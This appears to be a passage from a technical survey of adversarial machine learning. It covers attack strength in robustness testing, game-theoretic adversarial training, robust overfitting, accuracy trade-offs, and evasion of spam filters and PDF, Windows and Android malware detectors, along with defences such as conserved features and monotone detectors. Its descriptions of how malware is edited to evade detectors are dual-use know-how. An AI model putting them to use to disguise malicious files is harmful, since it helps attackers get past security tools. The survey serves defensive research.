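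A weak attack also makes a network look more robust in testing than it is. Suppose a network classifies inputs with one feature, x, by the sign of the score max(−x, 3x − 1) − 1.5. An input at x = 0 has label −1 and is classified correctly, with a score of −1.5. The attacker can move it by up to 1. Moving slightly left raises the score, so an attack that follows the slope from the original input ends at x = −1, where the score is −0.5 and the classification is still correct. At x = 1, however, the score is +0.5 and the network is wrong. A test that used only the slope-following attack would count this input as robust.

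Random starting points make the attack more likely to find the error. Each random start has a 37.5% chance of landing above 0.25, from which the attack reaches the error at x = 1, so the chance that ten starts all miss it is about 1%. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on several images and found that the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no attack using only slopes would do much better than PGD. Such a test cannot rule out a rare change with a much higher loss that none of the starts reached.

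In their tests, training on images made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the full ε in a single step, produced false robustness. A wide network trained this way classified 95.1% of FGSM images and 90.3% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy against PGD was 0.0%. It had learned to recognise only the narrow range of images that FGSM produces.

Many later defences also failed against stronger attacks. Some made the slopes uninformative, so PGD failed to find damaging changes that existed. Researchers now recommend adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence, and a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a combination of two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a method called FAB, and Square Attack, which does not use slopes.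 *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, reports that when AutoAttack's developers re-evaluated more than 50 defended models, they found that many earlier claims were too high by over 10 percentage points. AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so an adaptive attack can still find errors that it misses.

### Best responses that never settle

Stronger attacks alone do not make training converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a zero-sum game in which both players always find their exact best response. The learner trains a linear classifier with the regularised hinge loss, and the attacker can change each feature by up to ε. The features are independent given the label y, and feature j has mean yμⱼ. A feature is robust if |μⱼ| is greater than ε. Otherwise it is non-robust, because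 the attacker can move its mean to or past zero.

One experiment used about 2,000 features, and the attacker could change each by up to ε = 0.02. The first feature equalled the label y with probability 0.7 and −y otherwise. Each of the others had a mean of 0.01y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Each of these weak features is unreliable alone, but their average is almost always very close to 0.01y, so together they identify the label almost perfectly. The attacker can reverse the sign of that average, but a change of 0.02 barely affects the first feature.

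If the learner starts with a positive weight on a weak feature, the attacker subtracts 0.02y, which brings the feature's average to −0.01y. The altered feature now predicts the label in reverse, so the learner's best response is a negative weight. The attacker then adds 0.02y, which brings the average to 0.03y, and the learner goes back to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight of a non-robust feature cannot keep the same sign from one round to the next. They also proved that with enough such features and a strong enough regulariser, the learner keeps putting substantial weight on them, so training never converges. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' work went through a similar cycle with innocent words.

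The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium. The attacker shifts each weak feature by only 0.01, so that its average is zero for both classes. The feature is then useless to the learner, whose best response is to give it zero weight. The attacker has no reason to change either, because altering a feature with zero weight has no effect. Balcan and colleagues proved that the learner's weights are the same in every equilibrium and that non-robust features always get zero weight. Pinot and colleagues had found no equilibrium without random choice, but their game penalized the attacker for moving inputs.

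With a linear classifier, the learner can avoid the cycle by substituting the formula for the worst change into the loss and minimising the result directly. In the experiment this gave 70% accuracy with and without an attack, which is the accuracy the one robust feature allows. Alternating best responses gave 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% under attack.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell 0 from 1 on MNIST, with ε = 64/255. After ten rounds, the direct method had a robust accuracy of about 80% and the alternating method about 20%. But this difference depended on how far the learner moved in each round, which by default was five gradient steps on each set of attacked images. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, the alternating method's robust accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and with three by almost 20.

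Danskin's theorem explains the result for one step. When the step is taken, the attack is still the worst one for the current weights, so both methods have the same gradient. Standard adversarial training also takes one step per attack. The theorem on non-convergence applies to a learner that fits its classifier fully to each attack, so it is a weaker objection to standard training. None of this shows that standard training converges, because there is no formula for the worst change to a neural network's input and PGD only approximates it.

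### When the highest loss is not an error

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to having the attacker maximise the cross-entropy. A learner that wants few errors can minimise the cross-entropy because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the number of errors. This bound doesn't help an attacker, because a change to the input can produce a high loss without causing an error.

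An attacker who maximises the loss may pick a change that leaves the network right over one that makes it wrong. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two changes. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each. The network is still right, and the loss is 2.21. The second gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the network is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71.

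Robey and colleagues also give an example in which the attacker finds the exact maximum. A linear classifier gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and the attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Attacker's aim | Altered input | Scores of the three classes | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Right |
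| Highest score of a wrong class relative to the right one | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

With three classes, the cross-entropy rises if both wrong classes gain a little, but an error requires only one of them to overtake the right class, so the change with the highest loss may not cause an error even when another change would. With two classes, the cross-entropy depends only on the margin and rises as the margin falls, so the change with the highest loss also has the lowest margin. The mismatch between loss and error therefore matters for image classifiers with many classes, but not for a spam filter whose attacker finds the true maximum.

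The solution is to give the players different objectives. If fⱼ(x) is the score of class j, the learner's problem becomes

minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ),

where δᵢ maximises fⱼ(xᵢ + δ) − f_yᵢ(xᵢ + δ) over all allowed changes δ and all wrong classes j.

The attacker's objective is positive exactly when a wrong class has a higher score than the right one, so the attacker can cause an error if the objective's maximum is positive but not if it is negative. This is a bilevel problem like those for the text classifiers with pessimistic solutions, and the game is no longer zero-sum. Unlike the spammer in the prediction games, the attacker still only wants to cause errors.

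To solve the inner problem, Robey and colleagues use the "best targeted attack" (BETA). It runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the input change that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one. With ten classes, nine searches of ten steps each take about 90 passes through the network, instead of 10 for a single search. The guarantee assumes that every search reaches its maximum, but gradient steps on a neural network may not reach it.

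The weight update again treats the attack as fixed. Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this, because the attacker is not maximising the loss that the learner minimises. A Stackelberg learner would account for how the attack changes with the weights.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, also change the attacker's objective. Their attacker maximises a lower bound on the number of errors. They prove that the PGD attack then converges for two-layer networks. If the data are linearly separable, they also bound the number of training steps.

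### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often produces a less robust classifier if it runs too long, a problem called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on the test images peaks soon after the learner first reduces its step size, then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the loss and the errors.

The experiments used ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table compares the best version, chosen on separate validation images, with the version at the end of training. The TRADES training method penalises changes in the network's predictions under attack, and APGD is one of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD attacks.

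| Training method | Unaltered images, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96% | 42.66% | 1.62% | 41.56% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

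BETA training almost removes the decline. At the end of training, it beats PGD training by 5.6 percentage points against the 40-step attack. Against APGD the gap is only 1.5 points, but APGD evidently missed some errors in the PGD-trained network, since ordinary PGD found more. If the learner stops training at the best point, ten-step BETA and PGD perform about equally well against APGD, at 44.3% and 44.4%.

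The experiment doesn't show what causes robust overfitting, because BETA differs from PGD in its objective and also uses about nine times as much computation on each attack. Giving PGD the same number of searches as BETA, each from a different starting point, would separate the two explanations.

BETA is also useful for testing robustness. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it was about five times as fast. The targeted version of APGD came equally close with the same number of steps, so the gain comes from targeting each wrong class, which AutoAttack already did.

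### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 RobustBench entries, the newest from 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) checked four strong ImageNet models on 1,000 images. The table combines figures from both papers with the original 2017 result, which used PGD instead of AutoAttack.

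| Dataset and limit | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide network from 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Average of 98 models | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust model | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 models | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
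| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under changes that people hardly notice. The ImageNet attacks are half as large, so results on the two datasets are not directly comparable. The Swin-L figure comes from only 1,000 test images, so it is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way.

Swin-L has 197 million weights. Its developers trained it with a three-step PGD attack for 300 epochs, or full runs through the training set. Each training step needs about four forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, so the 300 epochs took roughly as much computation as 1,200 ordinary ones. With 1.28 million training images, that is about 1.5 billion forward and backward passes, each for a single image. A seven-step attack would have required about twice as many.

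A network can be robust to small changes and still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two of the four ImageNet models gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model agreed with people on about half of the images generated to make it disagree with another model. The average had to be one half, because every answer agrees with exactly one of the two models. A more informative result is that 17 other robust models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

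### The price in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel also measured how much accuracy on unaltered images the robust models give up. On average, they scored 7.9 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same design on CIFAR-10, 14.0 lower on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and 8.5 lower on ImageNet. Against the best ordinary model of any design, the losses were 12.0, 29.5 and 17.9 points. These larger figures partly reflect better designs and extra training data, so they overstate the effect of adversarial training. The same-design figure for ImageNet may understate it, because Bunzel used ordinary models trained with an older recipe.

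The data of Balcan and colleagues show how a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can arise. No linear classifier can use the weak features in these data without becoming vulnerable to attack, because the features that make it accurate are the same ones an attacker can exploit.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, give a more general account for two classes and an attacker who can move each input a distance r. They start from the fact that

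worst-case error = ordinary error + share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within r of an input with the other predicted label.

A learner can shrink the last term by drawing a simpler boundary, but this may increase the ordinary error. Suppose r = 0.01 and messages are spread evenly along one feature from 0 to 1. The chance of spam is 40% in a strip of width 0.02 and 60% everywhere else.

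| Classifier | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the strip legitimate and the rest spam | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| Labels everything spam | 40.4% | 40.4% |

A classifier that keeps the strip has the lowest ordinary error, but the attacker can change the label it gives to every message in the strip or within 0.01 of either side. A classifier that ignores the strip has an ordinary error 0.4 percentage points higher and no boundary to attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that in problems like this, every classifier has higher ordinary error, a boundary that can be attacked, or both.

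They also calculate how large the unavoidable loss can be. Let β measure how smoothly the probability of a class varies with the d features, and α how rarely that probability is close to one half. If β is the same in every direction and αβ is below 1, the best guarantee for the excess of the worst-case error over the lowest possible ordinary error is proportional to

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

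The first term shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, but the second does not depend on n, so in the worst case more data cannot remove the error that the attack adds. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, the second term is r^0.75, so halving the attacker's reach r reduces this term by about 40%. For some attack sizes, a learner that achieves the best rate for ordinary error must have a worse rate under attack.

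These results concern the hardest distribution in a broad class, and images may be easier. Zhang and colleagues cite Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024), who found that one classifier can be nearly optimal on both measures when the data has a simple underlying structure. In Bunzel's comparison with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, had the smallest loss, at 4.3 points. This suggests that part of the present gap comes from training methods. The size of the attack also matters. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

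### Robustness to other kinds of change

A network trained against one kind of change may have little protection against another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker changes each by 8/255, the total change has a Euclidean length of 1.74, far more than the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for Euclidean attacks. But an attacker with that Euclidean limit can change a single colour value by half its range, about 16 times the per-value limit of 8/255. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a guarantee against one does not cover the other.

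Training against one kind of change can give some robustness to others. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against per-pixel changes of up to 0.3, and it still had fairly good accuracy against PGD attacks with a Euclidean length of 4.5. However, its accuracy dropped sharply when the per-pixel limit rose slightly above 0.3. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) makes the more cautious claim that adversarial training works well at least against the kind of change used in training. A later benchmark, MultiRobustBench, supports this caution. According to *Auto-ART*, it tested 16 models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths, and their worst-case accuracy over all the attacks was below random guessing.

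The learner can train against several kinds of change at once by taking the worst of them in the inner maximisation, but this may reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs more than training against one kind does. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) used two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The network trained against a limit on the total size of the changes classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 81.7% for the network trained against that limit, a Euclidean limit and a per-value limit. Different researchers trained the two networks with different methods, so training against more kinds of change may not account for the whole difference.

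## Games over features tested on working malicious files

An image classifier's features are the image's colour values, so an attacker who can choose the features can also make the image. A spam filter or malware detector calculates its features from a message or file, so the attacker changes them by editing that message or file. Most of the games described so far instead let the attacker change the features directly.

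*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with PDF files. Some feature vectors match no possible file. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker can't add one and lower the recorded file size in the same step. The distance between feature vectors is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. He can easily add thousands of instructions that do nothing, which changes the features a lot, while deleting one script tag changes them very little but may stop the malware from working. A real edit also often changes many features together, because new code may need other code to run.

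### Swapping one word for another

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, published in 2014, Li and Vorobeychik studied a spammer who replaces a word with a synonym or a misspelling. A common transformation cost in earlier work was

Σᵢ aᵢ|x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the attacker. If every aᵢ is 1 and the features record whether a word is present, replacing "money" with "cash" costs 2, because one word disappears and another appears. Li and Vorobeychik instead gave each feature i a group Fᵢ of interchangeable features and used the cost

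Σᵢ minimum of aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ| over the features j in Fᵢ that the attacker changed.

In a message with "money" but not "cash", replacing "money" with "cash" changes x = (1, 0) to x′ = (0, 1). The cost is now 0 because the two words have exchanged values. Deleting "money" without a replacement still has a cost of 1. In simulations on Enron emails, attacks had a much lower cost under the new definition, and the difference grew with the size of the groups.

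Substitution is most effective against a filter that uses few words. Filters often keep only the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data, which reduces overfitting. If a filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", the spammer can replace "money" with "cash", and the word no longer counts toward the spam score. A filter with equal weights on both words would give the message the same score after the replacement.

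To measure this effect, Li and Vorobeychik ranked 3,000 words by how much their frequency differed between spam and legitimate mail. They trained naive Bayes, two support vector machines and a neural network on between 5 and 1,000 of the top words. The number of words that gave the lowest error tended to be higher under attack than without an attack. When much of the mail came from adaptive spammers, evasion could account for most of the errors, and substitution raised the best number of words further. Dense classifiers therefore have an advantage against substituted words as well as deleted ones.

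The simplest remedy is to replace each group of words with a single feature that records whether the message contains any of them. This often gave a lower error under attack than Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 Stackelberg filters on the Enron mail, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam.

### A Stackelberg filter that expects substitutions

Li and Vorobeychik's second method is a bilevel problem:

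minimise over w: α Σ max(0, 1 + w·x) over legitimate messages + (1 − α) Σ max(0, 1 − w·F(x; w)) over spam + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

α sets the relative importance of the two kinds of error, and F(x; w) is the message the spammer sends in place of x when he faces filter w. He searches for the lowest-cost version that gets through, using a limited number of test messages. If that version exceeds his cost budget, he sends the original. The penalty on absolute weights favours a filter that uses few words, while the spammer's replies favour one that uses more, so the solution balances overfitting against evasion.

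The problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is too large to solve directly, so Li and Vorobeychik grouped the spam into 100 typical attackers and started with a short list of possible attacks. They then added the attackers' replies to each new w, much as Teo and colleagues did for the invariant support vector machine. The method works with almost any cost function because it needs only the cost of each listed attack, but it guarantees only a local optimum.

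On Enron, Ling-Spam and a set of internet advertisements, the bilevel filter made fewer errors under attack than an ordinary support vector machine or the 2011 Stackelberg filters. It used more words when the spammer could send more test messages. However, the attacker in these tests searched the same way as the attacker in the training problem. The attacker also altered feature vectors instead of emails, so the tests do not show whether a reader would still understand the messages.

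### Four PDF detectors against edited files

Tong and colleagues tested whether training on altered feature vectors protects a detector against edited files. They used four detectors of malicious PDFs, all support vector machines with curved boundaries. SL2013 and Hidost use the file's structure, recording which paths lead from its root to its objects. Hidost merges paths with similar meanings, which reduces the number of features from 6,087 to 961. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of the file's content and metadata, such as counts of certain keywords. PDFRate-R uses the values of these features, and PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

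The real attack was EvadeML, a program that edits PDF files by trial and error and uses a sandbox, an isolated test system, to check that they remain malicious. The feature-level attacker instead chose x′ to minimise

f(x′) + λ‖x′ − x‖²,

where f is the detector's score. With yes-or-no features, the second term is λ times the number of features changed. In most tests λ was 0.005, so the attacker gained from any change that lowered the score by more than 0.005.

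Both kinds of training repeated the same loop. The learner attacked malicious training examples, added the successful variants to the training data with the label "malicious", and retrained the detector. Tong and colleagues describe this as an approximate way to solve a Stackelberg game. The table shows how many of 100 malicious test files each detector still caught after EvadeML tried to disguise them.

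| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature vectors | Retrained on edited files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

For the two structure-based detectors, training on feature vectors gave much less robustness than training on edited files, which produced a robust detector with the same features and as few as 40 malicious files. For PDFRate-R, training on feature vectors worked at least as well as training on edited files, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary files. The area under the ROC curve was slightly below 99%, compared with above 99.99% after training on edited files, and the loss was greatest at low false-alarm rates, where a practical detector has to operate.

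PDFRate-B's result surprised the researchers because the classifier differs from the vulnerable PDFRate-R only in how it records features. One possible reason for the result is that adding many harmless items to a file cannot change a yes-or-no feature any more than adding one can.

### Features that malware must keep

The feature-level attacker could erase any feature, including those that malware needs to work. Tong and colleagues therefore identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. An example is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. They found these features automatically by removing or replacing parts of malicious files and checking in the sandbox whether the result was still malicious. This gave 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for PDFRate-B.

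They then repeated the feature-level training with one extra constraint:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every conserved feature i.

The number of files caught rose from 62 to 87 for SL2013 and from 70 to 100 for Hidost. PDFRate-B still caught all 100 and had fewer false alarms than after unrestricted training. The constraint probably helps because, without it, the attacker can erase essential features, and training on the resulting examples makes the detector stop relying on those features.

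Ordinary feature selection does not find the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a penalty on absolute weights to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved, and the detector was easy to evade. They had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones. A feature can be a strong sign of malware in the training data just because attackers have not bothered to change it. For example, many malicious files name no author, but an attacker can easily add one.

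A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features caught all 100 edited files, but it did badly on ordinary files, missing 11% of malicious ones with false alarms on 4% of harmless ones. Harmless files can contain scripts too, so the learner needs the other features to tell them from malicious ones.

### Attacks that training did not include

Training on edited files prepares a detector for only one attack program. Tong and colleagues also tested the detectors against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to malware. Most of the detectors that withstood EvadeML after training on its edited files caught none of the MalGAN examples, while detectors trained on feature vectors with conserved features caught all of them. MalGAN produces feature vectors instead of files, but they argue that an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a PDF.

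Tests on real files gave similar results. An attack that imitates harmless files evaded most of PDFRate-R's defences when the detector was trained on EvadeML, but not when it was trained on feature vectors. Another attack, which hides malicious content in a harmless file, defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors. The feature-level attacker is less realistic, but it searches a wider range of changes than any single attack program.

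In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that training on unrealistic examples protected a botnet traffic detector well, helped text classifiers only a little against synonym swaps, and did not help a Windows malware detector. Generating more unrealistic examples did not change this. In the malware tests, the unrealistic changes moved the features a much shorter distance than the realistic ones did, and in different directions. In the botnet tests, the directions and relative distances were similar.

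For Android malware, *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) also reports that training on altered feature vectors gave little or no protection against edited apps. But it found that, unlike in most of the PDF results, training on one kind of edited app could protect against other kinds. Whether protection transfers therefore seems to depend on how much the attacks have in common.

Edited files are also slow to produce. In the Windows tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the realistic attack took 45.3 seconds per example, while the standard feature-level attack took 0.002 seconds. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that some malware samples yield few or no evasive versions, so a learner with little real malware cannot control the size or variety of its training set. Even so, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that adding correctly labelled edited files to the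 training data reduced evasion on two datasets. Many files in its collection could fool only weaker classifiers.

### What a real modification has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four constraints on an attacker who modifies real objects:

- He must have the means to make the change. He may be able to add code to a program, for example, but not remove any.
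- The object must keep its function, so malware must still do its damage.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive other processing, such as software that removes unused code.

An attacker who wants the features x + δ ends up with x + δ + η, where η is the side effect of making the object satisfy these constraints. These changes can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them exactly in advance.

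Side effects can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose an attacker has to lower a score by 3 and no weight is larger than 0.25. He must change at least 12 features, but he can do this by adding just two pieces of harmless code if each contains six features that each lower the score by 0.25.

In tests on about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two malware detectors. These were DREBIN, a linear support vector machine whose features record which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains, and Sec-SVM, a version that limits the size of each weight. By adding code from harmless apps, they evaded both detectors with every detected malicious app that their software could process. They had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, but the modified apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded DREBIN. Even before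 any attack, Sec-SVM caught fewer of the 5,952 malicious test apps than DREBIN did (4,108 compared with 5,330).

The ELSA-RAMD benchmark for Android malware tests altered feature vectors and altered apps on separate tracks, partly because of this gap (*DeepTrust*, 2025).

### Detectors whose score never falls

If an attacker can only add material to a file, the learner can require that additions never lower the score. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, state two conditions that are together sufficient:

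- None of the changes available to the attacker can lower any feature.
- The detector is monotone, meaning that its score never falls when a feature rises.

A file that the detector flags then stays flagged however many changes the attacker makes, whereas FDROP assumes at most K deletions. Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every detector robust to a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone detector on suitably processed features.

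A monotone detector is still vulnerable if it uses features whose values an attacker can reduce. For example, the share of a file made up of a particular byte falls when the attacker adds other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, with 40 features chosen because attackers can't easily reduce their values. The table shows results for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Robustness is the share of 200 detected malware files that none of eight attacks could disguise.

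| Features and detector | Area under the ROC curve | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER, ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER, monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen features, ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features, monotone | 76.2% | 100% |

Most of the robustness came from the choice of features. Making the detector monotone as well added one percentage point of robustness and a guarantee, but made it much worse at separating malware from harmless programs.

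Substitution breaks the first condition because it lowers one feature while raising another. If an attacker can replace one system call with another that does the same job, the detector can count the two together, as Li and Vorobeychik did with synonyms. Gimenez and colleagues built a neural network, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It reached 96.0% robustness with an area under the curve of 93.0% on EMBER features. Its guarantee holds only if the set of possible feature changes is finite and fully known during training.

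Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce the loss of accuracy with a detector called MalSets. It treats an Android app as a set S of text strings, such as the names of permissions. A neural network turns each string s into a list of numbers φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, and the score is

b + Σⱼ wⱼ · (maximum of φⱼ(s) over the strings s in S), with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

Adding strings can never lower any maximum, so the score cannot fall. The network that produces φ needs no restriction, so it can learn complicated patterns. It can also process strings that never appeared in training, so the learner does not need to select a fixed vocabulary. With the 10,000 features that the other detectors used, the F-measure of the monotone version fell from 38.4% to 35.0%.

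Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Their five attacks only added code, and none evaded MalSets. The strongest attack evaded an unrestricted version of MalSets 96.5% of the time when the monthly updates included no attacked apps.

| Detector | F-measure, no attack | F-measure, attacked apps also used in updates |
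|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted version | 48.1% | 36.7% or 30.3% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Earlier monotone trees | 23.9% | 23.9% |

The last column has two figures for the unrestricted version because the attackers either stopped as soon as an app passed or continued until it was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling. MalSets loses 9.7 points of F-measure when there is no attack and gains 1.7 or 8.1 when all malware is disguised. Its average F-measure is higher only if the chance of such an attack is above about 85% for the smaller gain or 54% for the larger. The guarantee might still be a reason to choose MalSets.

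### When a guarantee carries over

Let R(x) be the set of feature vectors of all working files the attacker could make from a file with features x, and let U(x) be the set of altered vectors the learner's model allows. If U(x) contains all of R(x), the worst loss over U(x) is at least as high as the worst loss over R(x), so a min-max guarantee for feature vectors also holds for files. Similarly, Pierazzi and colleagues prove that the attacker can succeed with a real object only if a feature-level attack exists under the constraints real objects impose.

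The guarantee is invalid if the allowed set U(x) leaves out changes an attacker can make. For example, a limit on distance leaves out a program with a large amount of added code, even if adding that code takes little effort. Vectors in U(x) that match no file do not invalidate the guarantee, but they can make the learner give up accuracy to prevent impossible attacks. *REPLICANT* (2026) writes the min-max problem for malware with function-preserving changes as the allowed set. This is the right set in principle, but training on it gives a guarantee only if the learner can find the worst change or calculate an upper limit on its damage.

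A Nash or Stackelberg filter also needs the right costs for the attacker's changes. Suppose a spammer will accept a total cost of at most 1 and would replace "money" with "cash". A model that assigns a cost of 2 to that replacement predicts that he will send the message unchanged. The filter is then trained against the wrong message, even if U(x) includes the right one.

The guarantee also depends on the software that extracts the features. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that exploited a flaw in how their version of PDFRate read files, causing it to miss features that were present. The detector that used only conserved features then caught none of the malicious files. PDFRate-B, trained on feature vectors whose conserved features were held fixed, caught 98% because it had learned to use other features as well. Despite this result, the guarantee no longer applied, because the attack had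 changed features that the model treated as fixed.

The set of possible changes can also grow as attackers get better tools. Gimenez and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the learner keeps its list of attacker capabilities up to date. For MalSets, the important addition would be a way to remove malicious features without breaking the app, which Herzog and colleagues describe as an open problem.
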